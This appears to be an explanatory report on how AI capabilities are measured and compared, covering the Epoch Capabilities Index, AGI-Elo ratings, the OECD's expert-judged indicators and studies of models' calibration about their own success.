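GPT-5's profile also shows that a weak ability doesn't always limit the others, since the model got full marks for mathematics without any long-term memory storage. The same weakness might well make it fail at a job that requires learning from colleagues over several months. How much a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task, so no single value of p, or range of values, can be right for all tasks. Someone who thinks memory is essential could set a minimum score for it and report separately whether the system reaches it.

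Fourati supports the area measure by comparing it with other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to the area measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the percentages have different meanings. GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. By Fourati's reasoning, the tiny model that scored 35.7% on the same benchmark would also look more general than GPT-5.

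### Why levels can't be averaged

The calculations so far treat a point for one ability as equal to a point for another, which is debatable. Averaging ordinal levels has a more basic flaw, because the numbers indicate only the order of the levels.

Suppose that Systems G and H receive levels from the framework by Morris and colleagues on three criteria. System G is Competent at planning and Virtuoso at mathematics and writing. System H is Expert at all three. The level numbers are 2 for Competent, 3 for Expert and 4 for Virtuoso, but one could just as well label each level with the percentile at which it begins:

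| Labels for the levels | System G | System H | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level numbers (2, 3, 4) | (2 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3.3 | (3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3 | System G |
| Starting percentiles (50, 90, 99) | (50 + 99 + 99) ÷ 3 = 82.7 | (90 + 90 + 90) ÷ 3 = 90 | System H |

Both sets of labels come from the same definitions and put the levels in the same order. The ranking reverses because the level numbers make the step from Competent to Expert equal to the step from Expert to Virtuoso, while the percentiles make the first step more than four times as large as the second. If the winner depends on the choice of labels, we can't learn anything reliable about the systems from the averages.

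Some summaries use only the order of the levels, so relabelling the levels can't change them. One is the number of criteria on which a system is rated at least Expert, which is two for System G and three for System H. The middle rating is Virtuoso for G and Expert for H, and the lowest is Competent for G and Expert for H. H is ahead on the count and the lowest rating, and G is ahead on the middle rating, because each summary measures something different. The overall level that Morris and colleagues give a system, the minimum it reaches on most tasks, also depends only on order.

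Coarse categories cause errors even when nobody averages them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied tables that rate hazards by probability and severity, usually in a few colour-coded bands. He showed that such a table can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Suppose a table divides probability and damage, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into low (below 0.5) and high. A hazard with a probability of 0.49 and damage of 0.49 is low on both, so it counts as a low risk. A hazard with a probability of 0.51 and damage of 0.10 is high only on probability, so it counts as a medium risk. But the expected loss, which is probability multiplied by damage, is 0.24 for the low risk and 0.05 for the medium one.

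Capability levels can mislead in the same way. A system at the 89th percentile of skilled adults in programming and the 49th in writing is rated Competent in programming and Emerging in writing. A system at the 50th percentile in both is rated Competent in both. The second system has the better set of levels, although it is only one percentile point ahead in writing and is 39 behind in programming. A matrix should include the percentiles when they are available, even if it also shows the levels.

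### Why one number might still be useful

A total loses little information if systems that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else. This is roughly true when AI models are compared with each other. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem to have little in common. If one model beats another at mathematics, it will probably beat it at programming too.

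This is consistent with the evidence that AI systems are jagged. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% in mathematics, and 1%, 2% and 3% on a memory test that most people pass. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, because every 20-point gain in mathematics comes with a 1-point gain in memory, yet all three models are far better at mathematics than at memory. The correlation shows how the models compare with each other, whereas jaggedness is the unevenness of a single model's abilities when measured against people's.

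Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlation. Models may have an underlying general ability, like the g factor in people. Or companies may work on many subjects at once, for example by collecting separate training data for each, so that every new model improves at all of them.

These explanations are hard to separate because many skills improve over time. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age. Likewise, a dataset that includes models from 2023 and 2026 will show strong correlations between almost any two skills that improved over those years. If companies' choices cause the correlation, it could weaken when they start to specialise. A shared general ability would make it safer to use the correlation to predict how a model will do on a new test.

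### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses this correlation to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a statistical method called *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, where students who took different exams often have to be compared. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 90% on an easy exam. If enough students have taken both exams, their results show how much harder one is, and the statistician can adjust for the difference.

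*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI by placing models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

- **C** is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty.
- **α** (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
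- **e** is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability increases further, the expected score approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

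A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only over a short range. According to the formula, models with ECIs of 166 and 174 should score 84% and 91% on WeirdML, so that benchmark still separates them. On ARC-AGI, they should score 99% and almost 100%. The index can compare models over many years because new, harder benchmarks still separate models after old ones become saturated.

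A computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the current version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. That version calculates a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is their average.

Like the geometric mean, the index has trouble with scores at the ends of the scale. Its statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to 44 points above. An AI model's other scores limit the effect of the choice of cutoff, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*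 that it still makes a difference.

### What the values mean

The ECI has no natural zero, no maximum and no point that represents human ability. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 25% more capable than one at 120. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people.

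These are some of the values that Epoch AI calculated from data available on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None, because it fixes the scale |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

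The last three models are within 1.4 points of each other, and each interval is more than 5 points wide, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5 was the most capable of them. But GPT-4's interval is far below the other three.

Scores have risen since then. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174 in November, compared with 166 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra.

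Even among the best models, one value hides differences that matter to users. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for the two subjects:

| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record mathematics score of 170, which means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. A programmer who chose Astra for its higher general ECI would have picked the model with the lower software score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Anthropic's models. The general index gives a good first estimate of a model's ability in a subject, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model on that subject.

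### Measuring the distance to mastery

The ECI shows how far apart two models are, but not how far either is from a goal. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, measure the distance to a goal by rating models and test questions as if they were chess players. When a model answers a question correctly, it wins the match, so its rating rises and the question's falls. The reverse happens when the model fails. For an image recognition test, they ran a million matches between 20 models and 5,000 images.

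This puts models, people and questions on one scale. In an example involving motion planning, which means choosing a safe path for a vehicle, the best AI system had a rating of 2041 and a human expert had 2252. The table gives their expected success in four driving situations:

| Difficulty of the situation | Best AI system | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1099 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 1521 | 94.7% | 98.7% |
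| 1875 | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| 2273 | 17.2% | 46.7% |

An average over mostly easy situations would make the AI system look almost as good as the expert. The gap is much larger in the hardest situation, and in driving, a rare situation may be the one that causes an accident.

Sun and colleagues define mastery as a chosen rate of success, such as 99%, against hard cases. Under the Elo system, an expected score of 99% requires a rating about 798 points above the opponent's. The hardest situation in the example is rated 2273, so mastering it requires a rating of about 3071. The AI system is 1030 points short and the human expert is 819 short, so neither has mastered the task, and the AI system is only 211 points below the expert.

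Anyone who builds a matrix with this method needs to state whether the target is a human expert or mastery, because the gap to mastery here is almost five times the gap to a human expert. The gap also depends on which cases are in the test. If the situation rated 1875 were the hardest one, mastery would require a rating of only 2673. Sun and colleagues rate six tasks, including question answering and code generation, on separate datasets, so the method produces a rating for each task's row in a matrix, not a total for general intelligence.

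### A missing ability can leave the index unchanged

The ECI depends on differences between models, so it is poorly suited to detecting an ability that all of them lack. Suppose Epoch AI added a test of remembering people's faces two days after seeing them, and every model scored zero. The program would rate the test as extremely difficult, but because all the models did equally badly, their ECIs would stay almost the same. Readers couldn't tell from the ECIs that the models had failed a test that people find easy.

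A plain average would be more informative than the ECI for a system that can't form memories. If memory is one of ten equally weighted rows, each with a fixed maximum, that system can't score above 90%. The ECI has no maximum, so a model could keep setting records by getting better at mathematics and programming while its memory stayed at zero.

Epoch AI notes that the index compares language models only with each other, so it measures how difficult a benchmark is for those models. In March 2026, for example, the games in ARC-AGI-3 would have looked extremely hard by this measure, even though untrained people could finish many of them.

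A system that gained the missing ability might not stand out either. The formula gives each model one capability score, so it can't represent a model that is average at everything else but uniquely good at remembering. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may have low ECIs despite being very capable in their own field.

The index may miss the ability to learn from experience. Epoch AI has models play a long, strategic board game repeatedly to see whether they improve. As of August 2026, they played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all with practice. By then, the highest ECI was more than 35 points above GPT-4's. Readers couldn't tell from that increase whether models had begun to improve with practice, so this ability needs its own row.

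## How reliable are ratings made by expert judgement?

Some rows of a matrix have no adequate test. If nobody has a good way to measure creativity, for example, a rater has to rely on what experts think, and it is hard to tell whether the experts are right. The OECD has twice asked computer scientists to judge AI against an existing test, which makes the weaknesses of such judgements easier to see.

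### Imagining how AI would do on a test for adults

The test came from the Survey of Adult Skills, which about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took between 2011 and 2018. In the literacy questions, people find and interpret information in texts such as job adverts, emails and web pages. In the numeracy questions, they solve everyday problems involving things such as budgets, graphs and measurements. The survey assigns both questions and people to levels, from below 1 to 5. A person in the middle of a level answers about two-thirds of the questions at that level correctly.

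In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether AI could solve each question. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes a second round in 2021, when 11 experts, six of them from the first panel, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online. The experts didn't run any AI system on the questions. They imagined one, under three rules:

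- It had to use techniques that researchers had already described.
- A team could spend up to one year and $1 million adapting those techniques to the test.
- One system had to handle all the literacy questions, and another all the numeracy questions.

Experts rated their confidence that AI could solve each question as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, or answered "don't know". The OECD counted 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", and usually ignored 50% and "don't know". It left out questions with tied votes, and AI's score was the percentage of the remaining questions on which most of the counted votes were "yes".

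Scoring each question by majority vote ignores the size of the majority. Suppose the same six of 11 experts vote "yes" on every question. AI scores 100%, even though 45% of the votes were "no". If one of those six switches to "no" on every question, the score drops to zero.

After the online round in 2021, the experts saw how their ratings compared with the group's average and discussed them for four hours. They could then revise their answers, but none of the 11 did. This process is a version of the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of ratings and feedback to bring experts closer to a consensus.

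### Where the range of 57% to 88% came from

The OECD concluded that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. These are the results behind that claim:

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Expected score of an average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Expected score of a Level 2 adult | 41% | 52% |
| Expected score of a Level 3 adult | 67% | 74% |
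| Average size of the experts' majority | 78% | 62% |
| Questions on which two-thirds of the experts agreed | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |

In numeracy, the experts' votes put AI close to Level 2 adults on easier questions and Level 3 adults on harder ones. About 57% of adults are at Level 2 or below and 88% are at Level 3 or below, so the width of the range depends on whether AI was ahead of the 31% at Level 3. It probably wasn't ahead of most of them, because AI scored 66% and a typical Level 3 adult would score 74%. Counting "maybe" as half a "yes" would raise AI's score only to 73%. The lower end of the range, 57%, is therefore much easier to defend.

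Even this range understates the uncertainty in the numeracy result. Of the 15 experts who eventually rated numeracy, five gave AI an average of 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more.

According to the OECD, the experts disagreed mainly because they had different systems in mind. One question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much the company owes her for her last trip. Some experts gave high ratings because they thought developers could train a system to read tables like this one. Others gave low ratings because they doubted that a single system could do this and also solve every other numeracy question.

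In the discussion, both groups seemed to agree that a collection of narrow tools could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was not yet achievable. An expert who answered 0% and one who answered 100% might therefore have had the same opinion of the technology.

The OECD tried to solve the problem in 2022 by recruiting four specialists in AI and mathematics, including Dan Hendrycks, and giving them clearer instructions. One still gave mostly low ratings, one mostly high ratings, and two were in between. This time the experts understood what kind of system to imagine, but they treated the year of preparation differently. Three took account of how close AI was to passing. The most negative expert rated the techniques as they stood, although he agreed with the others that AI would probably pass within a year.

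### A decline that didn't happen

Between 2016 and 2021, AI's literacy score rose from 55% to 80%, which fits the arrival of the first large pre-trained language models in 2018. But the numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points over the same period. AI had not become worse at mathematics, and the OECD itself calls the decline implausible.

One rater, Vasile Rus, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021. He explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time.

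The change in the panel's membership mattered too. Four of the six experts who took part in both rounds raised their numeracy ratings. If only those six had voted, AI's score would have gone up at every level of difficulty:

| Difficulty of numeracy questions | Six returning experts, 2016 | Same six experts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 and below | About 70% | 86% |
| Level 3 | 54% | 93% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 60% |

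Comparing only the two panels' total scores in numeracy would give the wrong direction of progress. The literacy result is more trustworthy because the six returning experts also reported a large gain, from 48% to 85%. Six people is still a very small sample, and the average change in their individual numeracy ratings was not statistically significant.

### Was the forecast for 2026 right?

In 2021, the majority vote was that AI could solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four specialists who joined later also expected AI to pass the whole numeracy test by then. The experts probably agreed more easily about 2026 than about 2021 because a system general enough to satisfy the pessimists would also satisfy the optimists.

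Three members of the 2016 panel had forecast that AI would solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions in the same year, but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The numeracy forecast was lower than the full panel's rating of the AI available in 2016. These three were the panel's most sceptical members on numeracy, so their forecast reflected that scepticism as well as how much progress they expected.

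Later models developed much as the 2021 panel expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in 2025. The panel's forecast had probably come true by then for questions made up of words and numbers.

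These results come from other tests, though, and the experts forecast success on every question in this one. Many of its numeracy questions use photographs, maps or charts, and GPT-5 got only four points out of ten for visual processing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that systems which excel on difficult benchmarks still fail at some basic tasks. Checking whether the forecast came true in full would require running a current model on all 113 questions.

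### How to measure agreement between raters

The average majority on the numeracy questions was 62%, which is close to what chance would produce, even though each expert had reasons for their answers and wasn't guessing. About 13 experts gave a usable answer to each question, and if 13 people each toss a coin, the more common side gets about 61% of the tosses on average. In literacy, about nine experts gave a usable answer to each question, so chance would produce a majority of about 64%, well below the actual 78%.

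A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two raters:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose that two raters each give 20 abilities a level from 1 to 3. The table counts the abilities that received each pair of ratings:

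| | Rater 2: level 1 | Rater 2: level 2 | Rater 2: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: level 1** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Rater 1: level 2** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **Rater 1: level 3** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The raters agree on 13 of the 20 abilities (4 + 5 + 4), or 65%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each rater used each level as many times as before but assigned the levels at random. Both use level 1 for 30% of the abilities, so they would both choose it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The figures for levels 2 and 3 are 16% and 9%, so chance agreement is 34%. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or 0.47.

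This version treats all disagreements alike, but a disagreement between levels 1 and 3 is more serious than one between levels 1 and 2. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost, such as the number of levels between the two ratings:

**Weighted κ = 1 − (observed cost ÷ cost expected by chance)**

In the example, the raters are one level apart on six abilities and two levels apart on one, so their weighted disagreement is 6 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8. By chance, they would be one level apart on 9.6 abilities and two levels apart on 3.6, a weighted disagreement of 16.8. Weighted kappa is 1 − 8 ÷ 16.8, or 0.52.

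Suppose a second pair of raters has the same totals and also agrees on 13 abilities, but differs by two levels on five of the other seven. Ordinary kappa is still 0.47, while weighted kappa falls to 0.29. The second pair's ratings are much less safe to use, but only weighted kappa reflects this.

Whoever calculates weighted kappa chooses how heavily to penalize each size of disagreement. If the penalty is the square of the number of levels between two ratings, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level one, and the first pair's weighted kappa becomes 0.58. Both versions also treat the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 2 to level 3, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. A reported weighted kappa needs a note of the penalties used.

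Kappa is most useful as a warning when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose that two raters each rate 20 abilities, giving level 3 to two of them and level 2 to the rest, but choose different abilities for level 3. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. They would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is about −0.11. The raters agree that most abilities belong at level 2, but they disagree completely about which ones belong at level 3.

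A high kappa doesn't show that the ratings are correct. Two experts who rely on the same outdated paper may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### The OECD's nine scales

In June 2025, the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which cover far more than literacy and numeracy. The OECD developed them with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and 25 researchers reviewed them. There are nine scales, each with five levels, and the ratings describe the best AI of November 2024. The OECD also explains which systems it had in mind:

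| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based programs for tasks such as planning logistics |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that plays board games |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
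| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and similar generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. The level 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a 2017 system, while language models are typically at level 2. A reader who took the table as a description of ChatGPT would overrate its creativity and wrongly assume that it can handle objects as a robot can.

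Every rating is 2 or 3, which the OECD says is an indirect result of how it built the scales. The experts listed the main steps from early AI to full human ability, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels. The AI of 2024 was therefore bound to be rated near the middle, so the ratings can't show that it was about halfway to human ability. They also can't show that it was equally advanced in language and vision, because level 3 describes a different achievement on each scale.

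The scales' treatment of invented facts shows how much the level assigned to a capability depends on who wrote the scale. The knowledge scale has AI overcoming this problem at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help with the same problem, at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that its experts differed on how hard the problem is and that it may need to make the scales consistent.

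The OECD also gives two versions of what a system must do to reach a level. In its overview of the ratings, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level. In its chapter on methods, AI at a given level can reliably simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level, though a particular system may lack some. The difference matters for language, where the experts placed models on the border between levels 2 and 3 and chose level 3, even though the models reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't keep learning. If models had to meet the whole description, they would be at level 2.

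Each scale has a single published level, so the table doesn't show how close the experts came to choosing another. The scales also aren't an independent check on the earlier exercise. The acknowledgements in the technical report by the OECD (2025) show that eight of the 11 experts from the 2021 panel helped with the indicators, five as authors and three as reviewers or advisers. Any blind spot they shared in 2021 could easily have carried over to the scales.

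### Have the ratings been updated?

The OECD called the indicators a "beta" version and planned to update them at the start of 2026. It also planned to recruit a panel of experts and survey them every month from 2026, as the University of Chicago does with economists. The surveys would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't measure.

Early in 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) also used the beta version. In late May, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no new ratings and no results from the panel.

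*The OECD AI exposure measure* puts the indicators to a new use. It compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels different occupations require, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap index". A smaller gap means that AI is closer to having the abilities an occupation needs. The gaps are smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that depend on judgement, responsibility and understanding people. If the experts placed AI one level too low on a scale, every occupation that needs more than that level would appear less exposed to AI than it is. Outdated ratings would cause the same error and distort any forecast based on them.

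### Listing what is missing instead of grading it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, describe the state of AI as of September 2025. They drew on interviews, a review of research and a workshop at the institute, and identified eight indicators of progress. They did not give AI a level for each. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary that appeared on October 23, groups the limitations under six headings and suggests what progress would look like:

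| Limitation | Possible evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks with results that are hard to verify | Winning essay prizes or other contests with human judges |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Completing longer tasks on benchmarks, and deliberate efforts to stay on task |
| Complex, realistic environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine |
| Reliability | Fewer invented facts and fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
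| Adaptability | Models that update themselves from new examples outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct, and papers in leading journals |

An indicator such as winning an essay prize is easier to check than a level, because people may disagree about whether a model's insight deserves a 2 or a 3. But these indicators don't have pass marks, so a rater who wanted to turn them into a row of a matrix would still have to decide how many prizes are enough and how prestigious they should be.

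AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to study what might hold AI back in the near future. It warns that the results don't represent the full range of expert opinion. Researchers who think AGI needs a fundamentally different approach might have named other obstacles. On the other hand, people who expect current methods to succeed have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of those methods. Even in this group, some thought AGI would be impossible unless models could keep learning after release.

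Most of the interviewees also agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. That judgement was soon outdated in mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, about eight months after the date the report describes. Readers given only a rating of "low" for original insight couldn't have told whether this result should change it. They can compare the result with the indicators, which also show what it leaves open, such as whether AI's hypotheses in other sciences hold up.

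### What judgement adds where no test exists

The OECD had decades of benchmarks for language and vision, but no formal tests for much of social interaction and creativity. For abilities without tests, an expert's rough estimate is better than no rating, as long as readers can tell it apart from a test result. Leaving these abilities out would make a matrix look more objective, but readers might assume that they don't matter.

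Experts can also work out why a system would fail, which a score often can't show. One numeracy question in the adult survey asks people to count packaged bottles in a picture. Computer scientists gave AI their lowest rating on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles hard for AI to recognise, although the counting is easy for a machine. If someone had only run the test, the wrong answer would have counted against AI's numeracy, even though the weakness was in its vision.

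Experts' reasons can be more useful than the levels they choose. For example, GPT-4o and the AIBO robot are both rated level 2 for social interaction. The OECD's commentary explains that GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information but no body and little perception of the people around it, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but much weaker problem-solving skills. An engineer trying to raise either system a level would need these details, because the rating alone doesn't show what each system lacks.

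## Can an AI system rate its own abilities?

A tester can ask a chatbot whether it will solve a task, then check the prediction by giving it the task. But the tester mostly can't check a chatbot's rating of its own general intelligence, because people disagree about which tasks should count, whom to compare the system with and how to combine the results.

### How to score a system's predictions

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated system succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of completing.

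Suppose a system states its chance of success before each of 100 tasks, then attempts them all:

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| **Average: 75%** | **100** | **45** | **45%** |

The system predicted 75 successes and had 45, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. The Brier score measures the error in the individual predictions:

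**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and a perfect score is 0. When the system states 90%, a success adds 0.01 to the total and a failure adds 0.81. When it states 60%, a success adds 0.16 and a failure adds 0.36. The total for all 100 tasks is 31.5, so the Brier score is 0.315. The system would have done better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

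Its predictions still contain information, because it succeeded twice as often when it gave the higher number. Replacing every 90% with 60% and every 60% with 30% would lower the Brier score to 0.225. Researchers measure how well predictions separate successes from failures with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The system in the example gets 0.65, with or without the correction. A system that gave 45% for every task would be perfectly calibrated on average but have an AUROC of 0.5, so its predictions wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it.

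### From quiz questions to open problems

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the lettered options matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with size but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Models trained to do this on trivia questions had some success at picking out the mathematics and programming questions they could answer, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects.

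Those probabilities came from inside the model, but most people ask a chatbot for a percentage, which can give a different result. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that the confidence ten models stated before answering was essentially unrelated to their accuracy until researchers trained them to predict their accuracy.

Later studies tested models' predictions about longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks and had a second copy of each model estimate whether the first copy's finished code was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model predicted whether it could settle open conjectures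 in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

| Model | Tasks | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Computer commands | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Computer commands | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Computer commands | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

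Every model was overconfident. Average predictions ranged only from 61% to 86%, while actual success rates ranged from 10% to 73%. A model that always predicted 80% would look better calibrated as it got better at the tasks. On one of the command tasks, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

A badly calibrated system can still make useful predictions. On the 87 conjectures, the model's stated chances implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than giving 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. Starting with those 17 would have helped a mathematician with limited computing time.

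The model was probably more overconfident in this study than it would have been on problems someone else had chosen. It picked conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and a list made that way will include many problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

### Do predictions improve with experience?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests whether a system predicts its own success better once it has started a task, and whether it predicts better after failing at similar tasks.

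Researchers first offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and it saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next. Over 512 series, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a growing profit. It hardly got better at telling which tasks it could do, but it became more cautious and turned down more of the doubtful ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, despite the failures it had seen. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their predictions, so the main problem was the predictions.

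In another experiment, ten models worked through 499 software tasks and, after every step, estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

Kaddour and colleagues found that seeing the finished work could make predictions worse. Before one task, a copy of a model estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. Another copy estimated 82% after reading the finished code, which looked plausible but failed. For all three models, predictions made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

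### What happens when models place themselves on an AGI scale?

Opper, an AI software company, asked models to rate themselves from 0 to 5 using the standards from *Levels of AGI*. Of the 37 that answered, 16 chose level 4, which means matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Another 16 chose level 3, four chose level 2, and one chose level 1.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose level 4, while the much newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose level 3. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT, which then ran partly on GPT-3.5, at level 1. The poll was informal and each model answered only once, so some answers might change if Opper repeated it. But a method that can put GPT-3.5 above GPT-5.5 isn't a reliable way to fill in a matrix.

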